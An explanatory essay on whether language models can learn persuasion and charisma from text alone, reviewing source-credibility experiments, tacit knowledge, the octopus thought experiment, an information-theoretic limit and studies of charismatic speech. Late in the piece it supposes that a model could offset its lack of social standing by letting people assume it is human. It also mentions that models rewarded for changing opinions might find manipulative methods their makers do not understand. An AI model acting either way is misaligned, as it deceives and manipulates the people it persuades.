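# Can Persuasion Be Learned from Text Alone? Language Models, Charisma and Social Context

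## What persuasion, charisma and social context are

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, without force. Advertisers, lawyers, canvassers and parents all do it, and researchers have recently tested whether large language models can too. These are computer programs that learn to produce language from an enormous collection of writing. Some people expect them to persuade badly, because writing does not record much of what sways a listener, such as a tone of voice or a favour owed. Others expect them to persuade well, because people have been writing down speeches, sermons and sales letters for centuries. The dispute draws on ideas from rhetoric, psychology and sociology that long predate language models.

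### Persuasion and its measurement

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, treats persuasion as one form of influence. Persuasion works through a person's own thinking and deciding, and the person could in principle resist it, which distinguishes it from coercion. This usage covers open argument from reason and evidence, as well as manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Some philosophers use the word only for open argument, but the broad usage suits experiments better because a participant told to change a stranger's mind will probably mix the two, and selectively presenting true facts falls somewhere between them. The person whose mind or behaviour the persuader tries to change is called the persuadee.

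Ordinary definitions also require that the persuader intend the change, which is hard to apply to a machine. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) therefore leaves out intent and counts as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of that.

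To measure persuasion, researchers compare people who received a persuasive message with people who did not. Suppose 2,000 residents of a city rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that the city should close its centre to cars. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group chats with a persuader who favours the closure. The control group chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, with these invented results:

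| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the persuader | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 12 − 3 = 9 points. The control group is needed because its members' answers changed too, perhaps because of a news story that week or because people answer differently the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including how stubborn their members are. Without it, the persuader might have been given the half of the city that was easier to persuade.

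Comparing two persuaders requires another group. If human canvassers talk to another thousand residents and move them from 40 to 49, their effect is 6 points, 3 fewer than the first persuader's 9. A headline could truthfully call the first persuader 50% more persuasive, so it helps to check the difference in points. To measure effects on behaviour, researchers compare the shares of people who act. If 15% of people who received a letter donate, compared with 10% of those who did not, the effect is 5 percentage points.

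An average shift of 9 points can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and the shift may be gone by the following month. Most such studies also use paid survey participants who agreed to read or chat. A field experiment is a randomized trial among people in their daily lives, who can ignore the message, hang up or keep their money.

### What is said, who says it, and to whom

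Aristotle held in the fourth century BC that a speech persuades through the speaker's character (ethos), the listener's emotional state (pathos) or the argument itself (logos), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric*. Modern researchers roughly measure one ingredient of logos by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. This includes claims like "The tram carries 40,000 people a day" but not "the tram is a joy", and false claims count as much as true ones.

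Aristotle's ethos is narrower than the modern idea of reputation, because speakers have to show practical intelligence, virtue and good will in the speech itself. A reputation earned beforehand falls outside the art of rhetoric, as do witnesses, contracts and oaths. He treated emotion in a similar way. He defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry jury must make the jurors think that someone has slighted them without cause. Speakers do all of this with words, and a written copy of the speech would preserve most of it. Aristotle also thought that a speaker's credibility matters most where no exact proof can settle the matter, which is the case in most political argument.

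Hovland and Weiss (1951) isolated reputation, the part he set aside, in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on controversies of the day and varied only the name at the end of each. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students read it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had called trustworthy in an earlier survey. Others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3% had called trustworthy.

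Across the four topics, the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the share in which it moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Scores on a factual quiz were nearly the same, at 84.0% and 81.5%. The students had taken in the same information but were less persuaded by it when it came from a distrusted source such as *Pravda*. The main analysis covers only 61 students, and the submarine article accounted for much of the gap, while the distrusted source did slightly better on the future of cinemas. Nobody read the articles without a named source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell, as they pointed out, whether a trusted name makes an article more persuasive or a distrusted one makes it less so.

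Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss supposed that readers gradually stop connecting what they read with where they read it. The rise has not replicated well. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran a sleeper-effect experiment seven times with 656 people and did not find the rise, though they did find that a trusted source's advantage can fade. Experiments on AI persuasion now borrow the 1951 design when they present the same message with different source labels, which tell the audience whether it came from an AI or a human.

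Social context is everything besides the words themselves that affects how people take them, including who speaks, their standing, the relationship, the setting and what both sides already know. For example, "You should see a doctor about that" means different things coming from a sister who is a nurse, an insurer or a stranger on a train. Social signals are the cues from which people read that context, such as a pause, a glance, a reputation or a favour owed. Static text is writing for a general audience, such as news, books and encyclopedias. Readers can understand it without knowing the writer, so it depends on few of these signals. A persuader can recover some of the context through personalisation, which means adapting a message to facts about the individual who receives it.

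### Charisma

Charisma is the ability to attract and influence people through how one comes across as well as through one's arguments. *Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that the psychologist Konstantin Tskhay and co-workers built from people's descriptions of charismatic acquaintances. The model has two components, influence over a group and affability towards individuals, and neither correlated with scores on a standard intelligence test.

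"Charisma" is Greek for a gift of grace, and social science took the word from early Christianity. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, used it to explain why people obey some leaders who have neither law nor tradition behind them. He defined charisma as a quality for which others treat a person as having exceptional powers, whether or not the person has them. He counted the Mormon founder Joseph Smith as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. Followers' recognition decides whether charisma is valid, and it probably disappears if the leader goes for long without success. The leader still plays a part, since followers want a sign or proof, and the leader regards their recognition as a duty, not a favour. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) gives the audience more weight and reads Weber as describing a status that comes more from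 recognition than from magnetism. On either reading, even a perfect recording of a leader would lack part of the charisma, because charisma consists partly of how followers respond.

The organisational psychologist John Antonakis has spent much of his career making the idea more tractable. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), in *Charisma*, define it as signalling by a leader that draws on values, symbols and emotion. Signals can be listed, and an earlier paper by Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, lists twelve. Nine are verbal:

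- metaphors
- stories and anecdotes
- contrasts
- lists
- rhetorical questions
- expressions of moral conviction
- statements of what the group feels
- high expectations
- confidence that the group can meet them

The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti then tried to teach the tactics. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers to a training group or a control group, and several hundred co-workers rated the managers before the workshop and three months later. In a second study, 41 business students gave a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later before independent raters. That study had no control group, so the researchers used ratings of general communication skill to subtract the benefit of practice. Across the two studies, training raised charisma ratings by an average of 0.62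 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that is enough to lift a typical speaker above roughly 73% of untrained ones.

Later results are less consistent. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Klüser and colleagues in 2026. In it, trained leaders used more of the tactics and followers generally rated them better, but not on every measure. Schuller and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) in which the tactics improved listeners' performance by 0.52 standard deviations in person but by only 0.01 in virtual settings. Those averages pool only four and six results, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that knowing the tactics is not enough to make them work through a screen.

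### Knowing more than one can tell

A good negotiator can see that the other side has lost interest but may not be able to say how. This is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. The best-known statement of the idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) begins with the example of cycling. People keep their balance on a bicycle without knowing how they do it, and some ride well despite holding completely wrong theories about it. He explains that cyclists rely on many small movements so that they can attend to the ride as a whole, and they begin to wobble if they attend to the movements themselves.

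Polanyi extended the account from bodily skill to judgement. People recognise moods in a face but can name the signs only vaguely. Medical students can memorise every symptom in the textbook and still have to see patients to learn diagnosis. He also described how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when his questioners showed him a film of the man walking.

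Polanyi's claim is about what people can put into words when asked, so their skill may still leave traces in what they write and say to one another. He accepted that careful study can reveal some of the hidden elements of a skill. A learner might also pick up a pattern from examples, as apprentices do, even if nobody has ever stated it as a rule.

### What a language model learns

Language models learn from examples in roughly this way. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Given "The jury did not believe the", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the next word in the real text is "witness" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that probability a little higher next time. Repeated over hundreds of billions of words or more, this process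 rewards anything that improves the predictions, including grammar, facts about the world, and some grasp of how people tend to answer an insult or an apology.

Jones and Bergen note that a model can learn argument, rhetoric and emotional language from pretraining, along with more information than any one person could hold, including obscure variants of conspiracy theories and the replies to them. But training a model only to predict text rewards it for producing text that resembles what people write, whether or not that writing convinced anyone.

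Post-training adjusts a model after its initial training. Developers may give it example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people which of two replies is better and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. They may also reward a measured outcome directly. Burtell and Woodside describe how the designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. By the developers' own count, it averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine when people text each other. A developer could reward changes of opinion in the same way, and Jones and Bergen warn that a model might then find persuasive methods its makers do not understand. Even without such training, a user can instruct a model to persuade.

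Today's leading models learn from more than text. Developers also train them on images, and in some cases on recorded speech and video, because customers want systems that can read a chart or hold a spoken conversation. Post-training adds information about how people react, which the original documents may lack, even when a rater's reaction reaches the model only as a preference for one reply over another. A model that persuades well is therefore weak evidence about what text alone can teach, unless we know what its post-training added.

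Language models raise three separate questions about persuasion. Can a model predict persuasion, such as which of two fundraising letters will bring in more money? Can it produce persuasion, by writing the better letter or winning over someone who argues back? And do people respond to it as they would to a person, once they know it is a model? Predicting and producing persuasion are different abilities, since a good judge of speeches can be a dull speaker and many successful salespeople cannot predict which pitch will work. People's responses also depend on more than the text. Hovland and Weiss's students read the same words as their classmates but believed them less because of the source named.

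## The argument that text leaves out the social signals

The case for expecting language models to persuade badly has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Persuasion depends heavily on social signals, such as a speaker's tone, reputation or relationship to the listener.
2. Writing leaves most of these signals out.
3. A system that learns from text can learn only what the text contains.
4. Such a system will therefore be bad at predicting what persuades people and bad at persuading them.

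Most support for this argument comes from researchers who asked the broader question of whether a machine can learn what language means from text alone. They wrote little about persuasion, so their arguments need some adapting.

Persuasion depends partly on social signals. Hovland and Weiss's students were persuaded less by an article when it was attributed to a distrusted source, but on balance they still moved towards its position. Aristotle expected speakers to establish their character and stir emotion within the speech itself. If words account for half of a persuader's effect and everything else for the other half, a machine that is excellent with words but has nothing else could match a person who is average at both. The argument holds only if social signals matter so much that skill with words cannot make up for them.

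### Learning by taking part

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, sorted the experience that a language learner can draw on into five levels, which they called World Scopes. Each level adds to the one before:

- corpus, a modest collection of text that specialists have cleaned and annotated
- internet, which stretches in the limit to everything anyone has written
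- perception, which adds sights and sounds
- embodiment, which adds acting on physical things and finding out what happens
- social, which adds dealing with people

"Experience Grounds Language" places most research in 2020 at the internet level and expresses doubt that more text would take it much further. One of its examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. The paper suggests that a learner might gather from text that oranges and baseballs both roll, but someone who has handled all three also knows that an orange has roughly the weight and texture of a baseball and peels like a banana. The example has not aged well, because people write about the weight, texture and peel of fruit often enough for a model to pick these facts up.

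Bisk and colleagues make a stronger case for the social level. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns from people's reactions how the word affects them, which a dictionary definition would not show. They concluded that to learn the effects of language "an agent must participate in linguistic activity", for example by negotiating, collaborating or comforting someone.

One reason to believe this argument is that reading conversations may not show whether compliments make people friendly. A reader will notice that friendly replies often follow compliments, but perhaps people compliment those who already like them. Someone who can give compliments on some occasions, withhold them on others and compare the replies can tell which it is, as researchers do with control groups.

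But a learner can use experiments that someone else ran. Psychologists publish their trials, and fundraisers report which of two letters brought in more money. A model can learn from such reports what a compliment does on average, much as a medical student learns the average effect of a drug. Reading helps less with a particular listener. Bisk and colleagues point out that "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to most people but hurt someone who once struggled at school. No published trial covers that person, so a persuader would have to know them already or find out by talking to them.

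### What writers leave out

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on two sets of questions about people. The first set asked about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, with three possible answers. GPT-3 chose correctly 55% of the time, more than 30 percentage points below people. The second asked where a character would look for an object that someone had moved, with two possible answers. GPT-3 scored 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are now out of date, but the explanation the researchers proposed does not depend on them. They attributed the poor results to static text, which has four features that make it a poor source for learning about social life.

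Writers omit what they expect readers to know already, a tendency linguists call reporting bias. An account of a dinner party will probably not mention that the guests waited for the host to start eating, though it may well mention a guest who did not wait. A learner who took such accounts at face value would misjudge how often guests wait.

Text also leaves out the words that a speaker chose not to use. If you ask where Taylor lives and hear "Somewhere in the U.S.", you infer that the speaker either does not know or does not want to tell you, because a more specific answer was available. Negotiators constantly draw inferences like this, such as when a buyer calls an offer "interesting" instead of accepting it.

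For persuasion, the most important thing text leaves out is how the words affected their audience. In conversation, speakers see whether the listener has understood and adjust. Sap and colleagues observe that static text has no such feedback, so a model learns from every document as if readers understood them all equally well. The model also learns as if every document were equally convincing. A collection of sermons may include one that filled the church and another that drove people away, with nothing in the text to show which was which.

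Finally, most texts follow one main character and describe that person's thoughts more fully than anyone else's. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about others. In one story, Aubrey earned money by babysitting Tracey's children. When asked what Tracey would want to do next, GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which fits Aubrey better. A persuader who made this mistake would argue from their own interests instead of the listener's.

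All four features are tendencies, and some kinds of text are exceptions. Novelists describe pauses and glances because readers cannot see them. Court reporters record questions and answers, and people in online forums argue at length and sometimes admit that they have changed their minds. Training collections contain a good deal of such writing as well as encyclopedias. Sap and colleagues themselves suggested that dialogues, and stories that spell out what characters think, might help models learn. They showed that typical documents contain little social information, but a very large collection of them can still contain a great deal of it.

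### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued more broadly that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it is trained on. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what the speaker intends to communicate. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering that intent, which concerns something outside language.

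They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

At first the octopus replies convincingly. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it says "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2, an early language model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

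The octopus story, often taken as a warning about how little machines understand, fits persuasion awkwardly. Bender and Koller grant that the octopus could probably keep up the islanders' daily chat, because such talk has a mainly social purpose and only needs to be coherent. The argument about social signals implies nearly the reverse, that a machine should find the social side of language hardest. Bender and Koller also stress how much the listener contributes. Islander A assumes that a person with intentions is replying, and she makes sense of the replies herself.

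A persuader can benefit from that work. If the octopus had overheard thousands of successful pleas, it might talk A into moving to the far side of her island without knowing what an island is. It would probably fail if A asked about a particular cliff on the way. The octopus can succeed without understanding its own words, because success here depends on what A ends up believing.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained purely on form. They accept that a learner could acquire some meaning from added information, such as records of conversations that note which ones succeeded or where the speakers were looking.

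### Expertise learned by talking

The sociologist Harry Collins makes an argument that supports both sides. In the mid-1990s he immersed himself among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Within a few years he could discuss their work as they did with one another, though he was not a physicist and could not have built a detector. In 2000 he had a heated argument about noise with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins maintained that results from a 40-metre prototype did not justify building detectors 4 kilometres long.

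Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise. Collins's earlier paper, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places it between knowledge that people can write down as statements and bodily skill. People acquire it by spending a long time talking with practitioners. They come to understand the practice well enough to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do, without learning to carry it out.

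The boldest form of the theory holds that someone who has learned only from talk can become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans doubted this at first. In 2007 they began a series of imitation games with blind people to find where it failed. In these games, members of one group answer questions while posing as members of another. To their surprise, they did not find the limit, even though blind people lack the experience of seeing that sighted people talk about. They have since said that the theory needs modifying for some conditions present from birth, because these affect early brain development.

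If a person can come to understand sight through conversation, a machine might come to understand charm without having a face. The case is stronger for written persuasion. Collins could talk like a physicist but could not build a detector, whereas someone who has learned to write like a persuader can already do most of what a written persuader does.

But people acquire this expertise through spoken conversation in a community. Collins and Evans regard language as a social practice full of tacit knowledge, and they suspect that a person's fluency would decay or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that reading the internet is a poor substitute. Children learn to speak, and learn what counts as true or decent, in a small group of people they trust, before they encounter school and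 written language. A language model starts with written language, and on the internet cranks and respected authorities appear side by side, with little to show which is which. This matters for persuasion because a persuader needs to know whom an audience trusts.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the point to expert judgement. They draw on a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through mostly spoken discussion within closed groups. Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot access, or at least do not yet have access to, such discussion. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and likewise attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information.

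Persuaders also share knowledge within closed groups. Canvassers swap stories after a shift, and experienced sales staff tell new colleagues which customers are only pretending to hesitate. Little of this is published, though sales managers write manuals and call centres record their calls. Nobody knows how much of the skill stays private. Collins's physicists are weak evidence of this because they were judging a paper, not trying to convince anyone.

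### A mathematical limit on reading words alone

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They describe a single act of communication with three quantities:

- M, the meaning that the speaker intends
- U, the utterance, which is the words the speaker produces
- C, the context, which is everything apart from the current utterance, including who is speaking and what they said earlier

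They measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely meanings has two. H(M|U) stands for the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words. It splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about meaning that remains when the listener has both the words and the context. I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the words leave and the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand one another, so H(M|U,C) is small and context removes most of the uncertainty that the words leave.

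The theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are K possible meanings, and p is the probability that a reader who has only the words picks the right one, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(K − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Because p appears on both sides, a computer has to search for the largest value that fits.

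The first step of the proof is that anything a reader works out from the words alone, including a language model's internal state, can hold no more information about the meaning than the words do. The second step uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to find the lowest error rate that the remaining uncertainty allows. This minimum therefore applies to every possible reader, no matter how much text it has trained on.

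Suppose that "Nice work" can mean four things: sincere praise, sarcasm, a hint that the conversation is over, or flattery before a request. Suppose also that the words alone leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which is meant. By Fano's inequality, someone who has only the words can then pick the right meaning at most about 64.5% of the time. This limit is the largest p for which H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3 is at least 1.5, where H₂ is the binary entropy function.

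Suppose the listener can see that the speaker is looking at a broken vase, and that context of this kind reduces the uncertainty to 0.3 bits on average. Context has then supplied the other 1.2 bits, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 96%.

The best guess may be right less often than the ceiling allows. If the four meanings had probabilities of 50%, 25%, 25% and practically zero, the uncertainty would again be 1.5 bits, but the best guess would be right only half the time.

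#### The experiments

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the theorem on small artificial languages, in which some symbols always had the same meaning and others changed meaning with the context. They then tried two real-language tasks with six models that had between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three of the six had also been trained on images.

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. For example, "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The researchers took 904,996 lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which dropped the pronoun, and trained a small network to recover it from each model's internal state. They calculated that the highest possible accuracy was about 0.93. A simple rule scored 0.85 by copying the pronoun if the line contained one and guessing "I" otherwise.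 None of the models, including those trained on images, did much better than this rule.

About 80% of the lines contain the pronoun, so these totals don't show how hard the rest are. For the lines that drop it, an overall score of 0.85 corresponds to roughly one correct answer in four, and the ceiling corresponds to about two in three.

The other task used a game in which two players see the same three colour chips and one describes a chip for the other to pick. "Darkish red" is enough for a player who can see all three chips, but it could mean many shades to someone who cannot. Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 rounds in which the players succeeded and asked how often a reader could identify the colour, within a set tolerance, from the description alone. At the tolerance they highlight, the ceiling was 0.70, and every model fell below it. This ceiling is less certain than the one for pronouns,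 because players describe colours in so many ways that the researchers had to estimate it using the models' own representations.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from one utterance without its context. It is much less relevant to what a model can learn in training. A model might learn from novels that people often say "Nice work" sarcastically when someone breaks a vase, and use that knowledge when someone mentions the broken vase.

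Much of the context is text. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of C, but their models saw each subtitle without the lines before it. Someone reading the whole script could recover many of the missing pronouns without seeing the actors. A writer can also describe the rest of the scene, as in "'Nice work,' she said, looking at the pieces." Cheng and Cotterell say that future work should examine readers who have more of the context, and that larger models might come closer to the ceiling.

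They also leave out exchanges in which the listener can reply, where a persuader who is unsure what "I'll think about it" means can ask. The same limit applies to people, since a human who sees only the words has no more information than a machine does. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect humans to win when both sides persuade by text, as they do in most contests between language models and expert persuaders.

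Persuaders can also do well on average while misreading many individuals. Suppose a persuader moves a listener 10 points after reading them correctly and 4 points after misreading them. With the accuracies from the "Nice work" example, a persuader who has only the words would average 7.9 points and one who also has the context 9.8, a difference of under two points. But if a misreading moved the listener 10 points the other way, the averages would be 2.9 and 9.2. Context therefore helps most where a mistake gives offence, as it might in a condolence letter or a quarrel between friends, and less in an argument about tax with a stranger.

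### What prediction and feedback can teach

Text contains more than it states, so a model limited to what text contains may still learn things that the text leaves unstated. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write can require more understanding than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A system that has to predict the primes after seeing only the product must factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes requires knowing a lot about that person.

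Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, quotes the researcher Ilya Sutskever's description of text as the shadow of the processes that caused it. Learning about those processes can help a model predict the text. In the transcript of a sales call, for example, a customer says, "I'd have to ask my husband." Some customers mean it, and others want to get off the phone. The rest of the call depends on which is true, so a model can predict it better if it picks up on earlier hints. Training therefore rewards the model for detecting reluctance, even though nobody has labelled the customer as reluctant.

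Bisk and colleagues had already doubted that training would lead a model to assume a speaker with a stable identity and a state of mind. They thought this assumption was not an efficient way to improve predictions, and that rare events have too little influence on training. A model can get most words right from grammar and topic, and a customer's reluctance may affect only a few words in a long call. Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly objected that a task can reward an ability without any actual system acquiring much of it. Only tests can show how much of this ability models have acquired.

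The reply from prediction also works only for social signals that affect what people say. If a salesman hears a customer's voice tighten and changes his sales pitch, the change appears in the transcript. But if everyone says what they would have said anyway, a model has no evidence from which to infer the tightness, and inferring it would not improve its predictions.

Some critics object that a system that only predicts the next word cannot have any social understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers that this confuses levels of description, because in the same sense human brains predict their next sensory input. The comparison removes one reason for ruling out in advance that models understand people, though it does not show that they do.

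Developers now also train models on human feedback, which Cheng and Cotterell note adds "a signal about communicative success that raw corpora do not contain". Collins describes this training as a kind of late socialisation, in which people correct a model that had no upbringing. He allows that future models might acquire something equivalent to an upbringing if they became good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects.

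Raters' feedback is a narrow substitute for taking part in social life. Raters rarely report whether a reply changed their minds, and they have no history with the model and will probably never deal with it again. Still, their choices contain information about how people react, which Sap and colleagues found missing from static text. A model trained on such choices has learned from more than text, so the argument as first stated does not apply to it.

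### Absent, hard to learn or impossible to use

People who say that language models lack social signals may mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

People who make this argument may mean that the signals are absent from text. In that case, neither a larger model nor a more perceptive reader could recover them from a transcript, and developers would need other data, such as recordings. Cheng and Cotterell's theorem supports a version of this claim for single utterances. Researchers could test it directly for charisma by comparing what judges can tell from a transcript with what they can tell from audio or video of the same speech.

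The signals may instead be present in text but hard to learn, because they are rare, indirect or scattered over many documents. Most of what Sap and colleagues say about static text fits this explanation better than the idea that the signals are absent. Larger models and better feedback should then help, and until they do, a skilled human should be able to notice things in a transcript that a model misses. If a later model does well on text that an earlier one handled badly, the information must have been in the text.

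Finally, a model might learn the signals perfectly well and still be unable to use them. A sister who is a nurse can say "You should see a doctor about that" and get her brother to go. A model may be able to predict what she will say, when she will say it and that it will work. But if the model gives the same advice, the brother may ignore it, because the model is not his sister and has never looked after anyone. It also has no reputation to stake and is owed no favours, and more training data would not change that. Bisk and colleagues touched on this when they wrote that artificial agents would need enough identity for people to grant them social standing.

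Researchers can use source labels to test the effect of a model's missing standing. A model can also get round the problem by letting people assume it is human, or by writing for someone who already has standing. If the sister asks a model how to talk to her brother and then phones him herself, he hears the model's words from her, a nurse he trusts.

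## How much charisma survives in a transcript

If persuasive power lies mainly in voice, face and presence, a charismatic speech should lose most of its force in a transcript. People often repeat the claim that words contribute only 7% of communication. It goes back to experiments from 1967 in which listeners judged a speaker's attitude from single words said in different tones, a task very different from listening to a speech or a sales call. Schuller and colleagues call the figure a myth and point out that a strong signal in one channel, such as the voice, can make up for a weak one in another. A better test is to compare the effects of the same words with and without the voice.

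### Charisma heard and read

In *Acoustic/Prosodic and Lexical Correlates of Charismatic Speech* (2005), Rosenberg and Hirschberg asked eight Americans to judge 45 clips of the candidates for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Each clip lasted 2 to 28 seconds and repeated until the listener had used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate 26 statements about the speaker, including "The speaker is charismatic". In 2009 Rosenberg and Hirschberg published a comparison of ratings of political speech heard aloud with ratings of transcripts.

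Listeners rated speakers as more charismatic when their voices were higher, faster and more varied in pitch. Clips with more first-person pronouns, longer words or more words overall also scored higher, while the topic made no significant difference.

Schuller and colleagues reported that two of the cues worked differently in transcripts. First-person pronouns were associated with higher ratings in speech but not in transcripts. Hesitations and false starts lowered ratings more in transcripts, possibly because people expect them in speech but not in writing. A transcript can therefore make speakers seem less charismatic both by omitting their voice and by preserving hesitations their listeners barely noticed.

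Despite these differences, readers and listeners may still have ranked the candidates in much the same order, since two groups can respond to different cues and reach similar judgments. Even people who hear the same recording do not agree especially well about charisma. In *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?*, Yang, Huynh and colleagues (2020) found agreement of 0.296 among their raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier studies had found between 0.22 and 0.31. Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of some of this disagreement, but an average of eight listeners is still imprecise.

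Yang and colleagues took 60 20-second clips from YouTube, half of them of women, and 15 to 20 people rated each one. They avoided celebrities so that raters would not recognise the speakers. Recognition may have affected Rosenberg and Hirschberg's 2005 ratings. Their listeners gave an average of 3.28 to speakers they recognised and 2.99 to the others, though charismatic candidates may simply become better known.

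Louder, higher-pitched, faster and more varied voices again scored higher for charisma. The correlations between charisma and these vocal features ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with types of word, such as question words or words about sadness, ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. Both ranges include results from separate analyses of men and women.

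The results for words are less reliable than those figures suggest. Yang and colleagues tested 73 categories of word and found six linked to ratings among speakers as a whole, but chance alone would produce three or four apparent links at the usual 5% threshold. One of the six conflicts with the earlier study, because speakers who used more first-person pronouns received lower ratings. People may react differently to a candidate saying "we" than to a lecturer saying "I". Counting words is also a crude way to measure what someone says. For example, speakers who asked questions tended to get higher ratings, but word counts can't show whether the questions were good.

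The raters in this study also recorded themselves reading a short passage about a car-rental app, first naturally and then in a "charismatic" voice. The second time, they spoke louder, higher and with more variation in pitch. The words were the same both times, so a transcript would lose any charisma they had added.

People can even judge charisma in a language they do not understand. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of American, Palestinian, and Swedish Perception of Charismatic Speech*, Biadsy, Rosenberg and colleagues had Americans who knew no Arabic rate political speech in Palestinian Arabic. Across the study, the ratings of non-native listeners correlated strongly with those of native listeners. A voice evidently carries a lot of information about charisma. But words may carry much of the same information, since a speaker with a passionate tone often uses passionate language too.

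### Tactics that a writer can use

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti taught people twelve charisma tactics. A transcript preserves the nine verbal ones, such as metaphors and contrasts, but loses the three nonverbal ones (gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice). The researchers taught all twelve together, so their results don't show how much of the rise in charisma ratings came from the verbal tactics.

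Schuller and colleagues report that in eight of ten US presidential races, the candidate who used the verbal tactics more often won. This evidence is only suggestive, because ten races are very few and the winners' voices, faces and parties could also have helped them. The *Deep Learning of Charisma* abstract from the University of Lausanne describes a neural network that can infer charismatic tactics from text, so a machine can find at least some of the signals there.

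The meta-analysis that found almost no benefit from the tactics in virtual settings is harder to interpret. Its six virtual results ranged from −0.25 to 0.17 standard deviations. A video call transmits the speaker's words, voice and face, so the verbal tactics may need a live audience to work, but the result does not show that they depend on voice or face.

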